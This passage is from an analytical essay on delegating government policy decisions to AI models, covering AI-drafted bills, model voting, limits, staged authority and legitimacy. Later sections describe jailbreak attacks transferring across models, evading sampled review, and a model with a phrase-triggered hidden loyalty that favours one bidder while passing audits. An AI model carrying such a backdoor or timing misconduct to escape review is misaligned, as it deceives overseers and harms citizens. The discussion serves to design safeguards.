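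Thorough review is possible but slow. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put bills into legal form for the lower house of the US Congress, now receives many drafts written with ChatGPT or Claude. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which a person who has advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves. The claim comes from one anonymous source, but the errors are plausible. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions drafts that define "state" as the 50 states only, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from federal programmes.

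The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments in the last full Congress. Split among its current 78 lawyers, that would be about 670 documents each over two years, or more than one every working day. If AI makes drafts easier to produce, the lawyers will have less time to read each one. The people who send the drafts may also be less able to help, because congressional staff who draft with AI don't learn the issues as deeply, according to Engadget.

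A ministry could slow this decay. It could plant a known mistake in one of every 50 files and count how many the official catches, as airports do with fake images of weapons. It could also have the official decide a random tenth of cases before seeing the model's answer, which would show how often the two agree independently. Following the CRAFT principles would help keep reviewers competent, though checking the output against original sources would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

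### Several models voting

A ministry could also put the same question to several reviewers and follow the majority. Suppose three reviewers each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a family qualifies, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. But if the reviewers are three copies of one model with the same faults, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 90% of the time, no better than a single reviewer.

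Different models will fall in between. If the three were all right or all wrong together on half the files, and erred independently on the other half, the majority would be right 93.6% of the time. Models from different companies may share many faults, because they learn from much of the same text.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test of majority voting. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. If a ministry took a majority vote of Opus 4.5 and two of those models, and the two responded independently, an attack that worked on Opus 4.5 would also work on at least one of the others, and so win the vote, 69% to 96% of the time. Finding an attack that worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, was difficult, but once an attacker had one, the other two votes would offer little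 protection.

The ministry could instead require all three to agree and send every other case to a person. The same attack would then succeed only 19% to 66% of the time. On ordinary files, three independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time would disagree on 27% of cases, which officials would then have to review. That is a lot of work, but these are the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

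Voting also assumes that there is a right answer. Three models could all accurately forecast the effects of a £36,000 income limit and still give different answers on whether it was worth the money.

### Limits and expiry dates

Parliament could reduce the harm from a mistake by restricting what the model can do. For example, it might let the model set the income limit only between £29,000 and £31,000. An ordinary line of code could enforce that range, whatever a submission said. If each extra £1,000 on the limit costs £25 million a year, someone with complete control of the model could raise spending by no more than £50 million a year. Output filters cannot offer the same guarantee for the text of a statute, because they would have to identify bad laws.

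A cap on yearly changes would help too. If the limit could rise by only £500 a year, the association would have to succeed twelve years in a row to move it from £30,000 to £36,000. But the cap would also prevent a large increase when one was justified, such as after a sudden 15% jump in rents, so the ministry would need a quick way to refer such cases to parliament. Tighter restrictions leave the model with less to decide, and at some point it would be simpler to have a minister choose the number.

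The AI's access also needs limits. Rama says Diella will compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that companies don't have to collect the paperwork. Diella only needs to read the registers to do that. If it could also edit them, anyone who hijacked it could alter the evidence as well as the decision.

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, so a bad law can end without anyone acting to repeal it. This would help with rules that go wrong slowly, such as an income limit that inflation erodes, and with Cuéllar and Huq's worry that an adaptable law could let a long-gone majority keep governing. But a housing benefit shouldn't just stop, because families depend on it. Parliament could make only the model's authority expire and keep the last income limit that people had approved in force.

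Renewal can also become a habit. If legislators review the model every three years and have an even chance of noticing a given fault each time, they will take two reviews on average to notice it. They would probably miss more faults if the model also wrote the report on its own performance.

### Widening authority in stages

Utah is giving an AI authority more cautiously. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

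If the physician found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, Utah could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without a mistake, it could be equally confident that the rate was below about 0.6%. An error that happened once in 1,000 cases on average would still have about a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases.

A similar scheme could work for exemptions from the income limit, since a ministry might decide 500 of those in a week. It could not work for the limit itself, because if the ministry sets that once a year, the model would need 500 years to complete Utah's first two stages. Staged authority therefore suits small, frequent decisions, and the case for an AI policymaker is hardest to test on the decisions that matter most.

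Acne patients also have little reason to manipulate the system. A lobbyist who knew the review schedule could behave well while officials were reading every decision, then wait to manipulate the system until they checked only a sample. If officials check a random 5% of decisions, a fraudster who obtains 100 false exemptions has a 99.4% chance of having at least one checked, but someone who needs only one valuable decision has a 95% chance of escaping review. The ministry could reduce this risk by always reviewing the largest decisions and by hiring people to attack the system at every stage.

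The Emirati target sets a two-year deadline for handing half of government operations over to AI, regardless of the model's record by then. Utah at least makes officials wait for a certain number of cases before they hand over the work.

### Would reliability be enough?

Some people would object to an AI policymaker even if it never made a mistake. They believe that rulers must answer to the people they rule, and that accuracy cannot replace this accountability.

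The philosopher John Danaher sets out a version of this view in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is Danaher's term for government in which algorithms make or shape the decisions. Such a system might produce better results than people do, but Danaher argues that legitimate government also requires that people can take part in public decisions and understand the reasons for them, and that complex algorithms can make both impossible. Danaher compares this with an old objection to rule by experts. Even if the experts are right, the rest of us may have no way to see that they are, and we can reasonably refuse to obey people whose only claim to authority is that they know better.

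A family that loses its benefit when the limit changes can ask the minister for reasons, challenge the decision in court and vote against the government at the next election. A model can produce reasons, but these may not be what led to its answer, and it has no seat to lose in an election. The lawyer Kay Firth-Butterfield told Transformer that the public has no ability to question how and why lawmakers used AI tools, and she was talking about tools that only help with drafting.

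John Nay, who studies law and AI, adds a different reason in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), which showed that a language model could pick out bills that mattered to a company and write to the bills' sponsors about them. Nay thinks law could help to align AI because it records what a society has decided about its values. If AI systems heavily influence the law, it will partly record their output, and developers will lose an independent standard for judging those systems. This would weaken Kolt and colleagues' idea of designing AI around existing law.

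Schneier and Sanders think AI should strengthen individual people in government and should not automate the decisions of a central authority. In Schneier on Security, they say they may prefer a legislator who drafts with a trustworthy AI tool the legislator controls to one who depends on lobbyists for the wording. They worry more about a single company's product becoming dominant across the courts. Their principle also has a practical advantage, since a hundred offices with different tools are less likely to make the same mistake at once.

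How far one accepts all this depends on what makes a government legitimate. If legitimacy comes mainly from good results, as in Scott Alexander's comparison of the state with a service provider, then a reliable enough model would have as good a claim to decide as anyone. But if people have a right to a say in the rules they live under, accuracy alone can't justify letting a model decide. Most people probably believe some of each. A family that can't pay its rent may care more about getting the right limit than about who chose it, but may feel differently when the model decides against them.

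### Legislatures already delegate

Elected politicians already leave most public decisions to others. Legislatures let central banks set interest rates and regulators write safety rules. Few voters could explain how an interest rate decision was made, and they can't vote out a central banker. If that is acceptable, it isn't clear why letting a model set the income limit would be illegitimate in itself.

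However, officials hold delegated power under conditions. The legislature states the purpose, can call officials to explain themselves, and can take the power back. Courts can overturn what officials do, and an official who takes a bribe can go to prison. A legislature could keep some of these conditions for a model by stating the purpose in law, giving families a right of appeal to a person, and making a named minister responsible for every decision.

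Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes an Albanian decree in which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella's virtual ministry. But the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the main opposition party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, argues in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) that a specific person should be legally responsible for them.

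Maryam Al Hammadi, the minister in charge of the Emirati government's legislative AI, gave the example of an AI agent that issues trade licences. Al Bayan reports that she thinks applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. That would give a shopkeeper a remedy against an error, but not a vote on the licensing rules, and the country has no direct elections for legislators.

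Making a named minister responsible only helps if the minister can control the outcome. A minister who is formally responsible for 100,000 model decisions a year can't consider each one, and voters may come to see the minister's apologies as a formality. The minister could still answer for the choice of model, its instructions and how closely officials watched it.

LawAI proposes involving the legislature earlier, by having Congress approve major government AI deployments. The proposal's title borrows "advice and consent", the US constitution's phrase for the Senate's power to confirm judges and senior officials. A good argument for treating deployments like appointments is that a system that replaces thousands of caseworkers could affect more people than most officials who face public Senate hearings, and it would remove staff who might have refused an unlawful order. Congress could also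 attach conditions to its approval, including stages like Utah's and an expiry date.

The proposal would be hard to apply because developers release new models every few months, and a new version can behave differently on the same file. If Congress had to approve each one, agencies would be stuck with old models, some of them easier to attack. If it approved only the first, its approval would soon apply to a system that had been replaced. Congress would also have to distinguish major deployments from minor ones, and agencies would have a reason to split a large system into small pieces. A Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever the president wanted, though it would have to do so in public, before the system took over the work.

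### Who controls the model

The people in charge of the model may not want it to work properly, though everything so far assumes that they do. Kayser-Bril points out that rigging a tender is normally risky, because officials and companies have to conspire and one of them may talk. If a system that nobody can audit picks the winners, an insider could alter its code or training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. The charges against the heads of the agency that runs Diella concern ordinary tender-rigging, but they make this worry more than theoretical.

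Other people have access too. Microsoft and OpenAI supplied Diella's technology, and the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight helped write the Emirati white paper. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator who uses AI to summarise bills, told Transformer that an AI company might subtly shape what its model writes about laws that affect the company. *AI-Generated Law* predicts that powerful people will use AI to create what the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", loopholes that may go unnoticed until they take effect.

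A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has made it favour a person or group in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Suppose a model judges 1,000 tenders, 100 of them are close calls, and the company it favours bids in 20 of those 100. A fair judge would award the company about 10 of the 20, but the model awards it 15 and judges every other tender fairly. An official who read any one of these decisions would find it reasonable, because the bids were close. The model would pass Utah's stages with an excellent record.

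Auditors could not easily use statistics to detect a model that secretly favored one company's bids. A company with an even chance in each of 20 tenders would win 15 or more about 2% of the time. Among 300 companies with similar records, about six would do that well by luck. An auditor who already suspected a particular company could investigate it further, but one searching for any suspicious pattern would find several innocent ones. The model could also favor the company only when a bid contained a certain phrase, and tests without that phrase would not detect the bias.

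Having several models vote would help only if the same insider had not tampered with the others. Limits on what the model can do are more reliable, because they don't depend on its motives. For example, a rule that kept AI out of tenders above €1 million would restrict a disloyal model as much as a careless one.

The ministry could also divide control of the model among several bodies. One could choose the model, another write its instructions, and a third record every file and answer. If the ministry runs the model so that the same input always produces the same output, an auditor could rerun any decision and confirm that nobody had swapped the model or altered its instructions. Rerunning decisions would not detect a loyalty trained into the model before it arrived. To detect that, auditors would need to know how the developer had trained the model. Von Rechenberg's *Warum Albaniens virtuelle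 Ministerin mehr Schein als Sein ist* reports complaints that no outsider knows what data Diella uses or how its developers trained it.

If the ministry released its model so that anyone could look for hidden loyalties, insiders would find it harder to plant them, but the landlords' association would get an exact copy to practise fooling. If the ministry kept the model secret, the public would have to trust the people who ran it. As a compromise, the ministry could give copies to the courts, the national auditor and the opposition parties, which have different reasons to look for faults, and forbid them to pass the copies on.

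Rama's newer promise, that anyone will be able to check a tender by hand, partly avoids this problem. A losing company could work out the scores from the published criteria and the competing bids, without access to the model, and go to court if its results were different. But this works only where the criteria determine the result. If the decision was a close judgement that went to a favoured rival, the losing company could calculate the scores correctly and still have no evidence to give the court.
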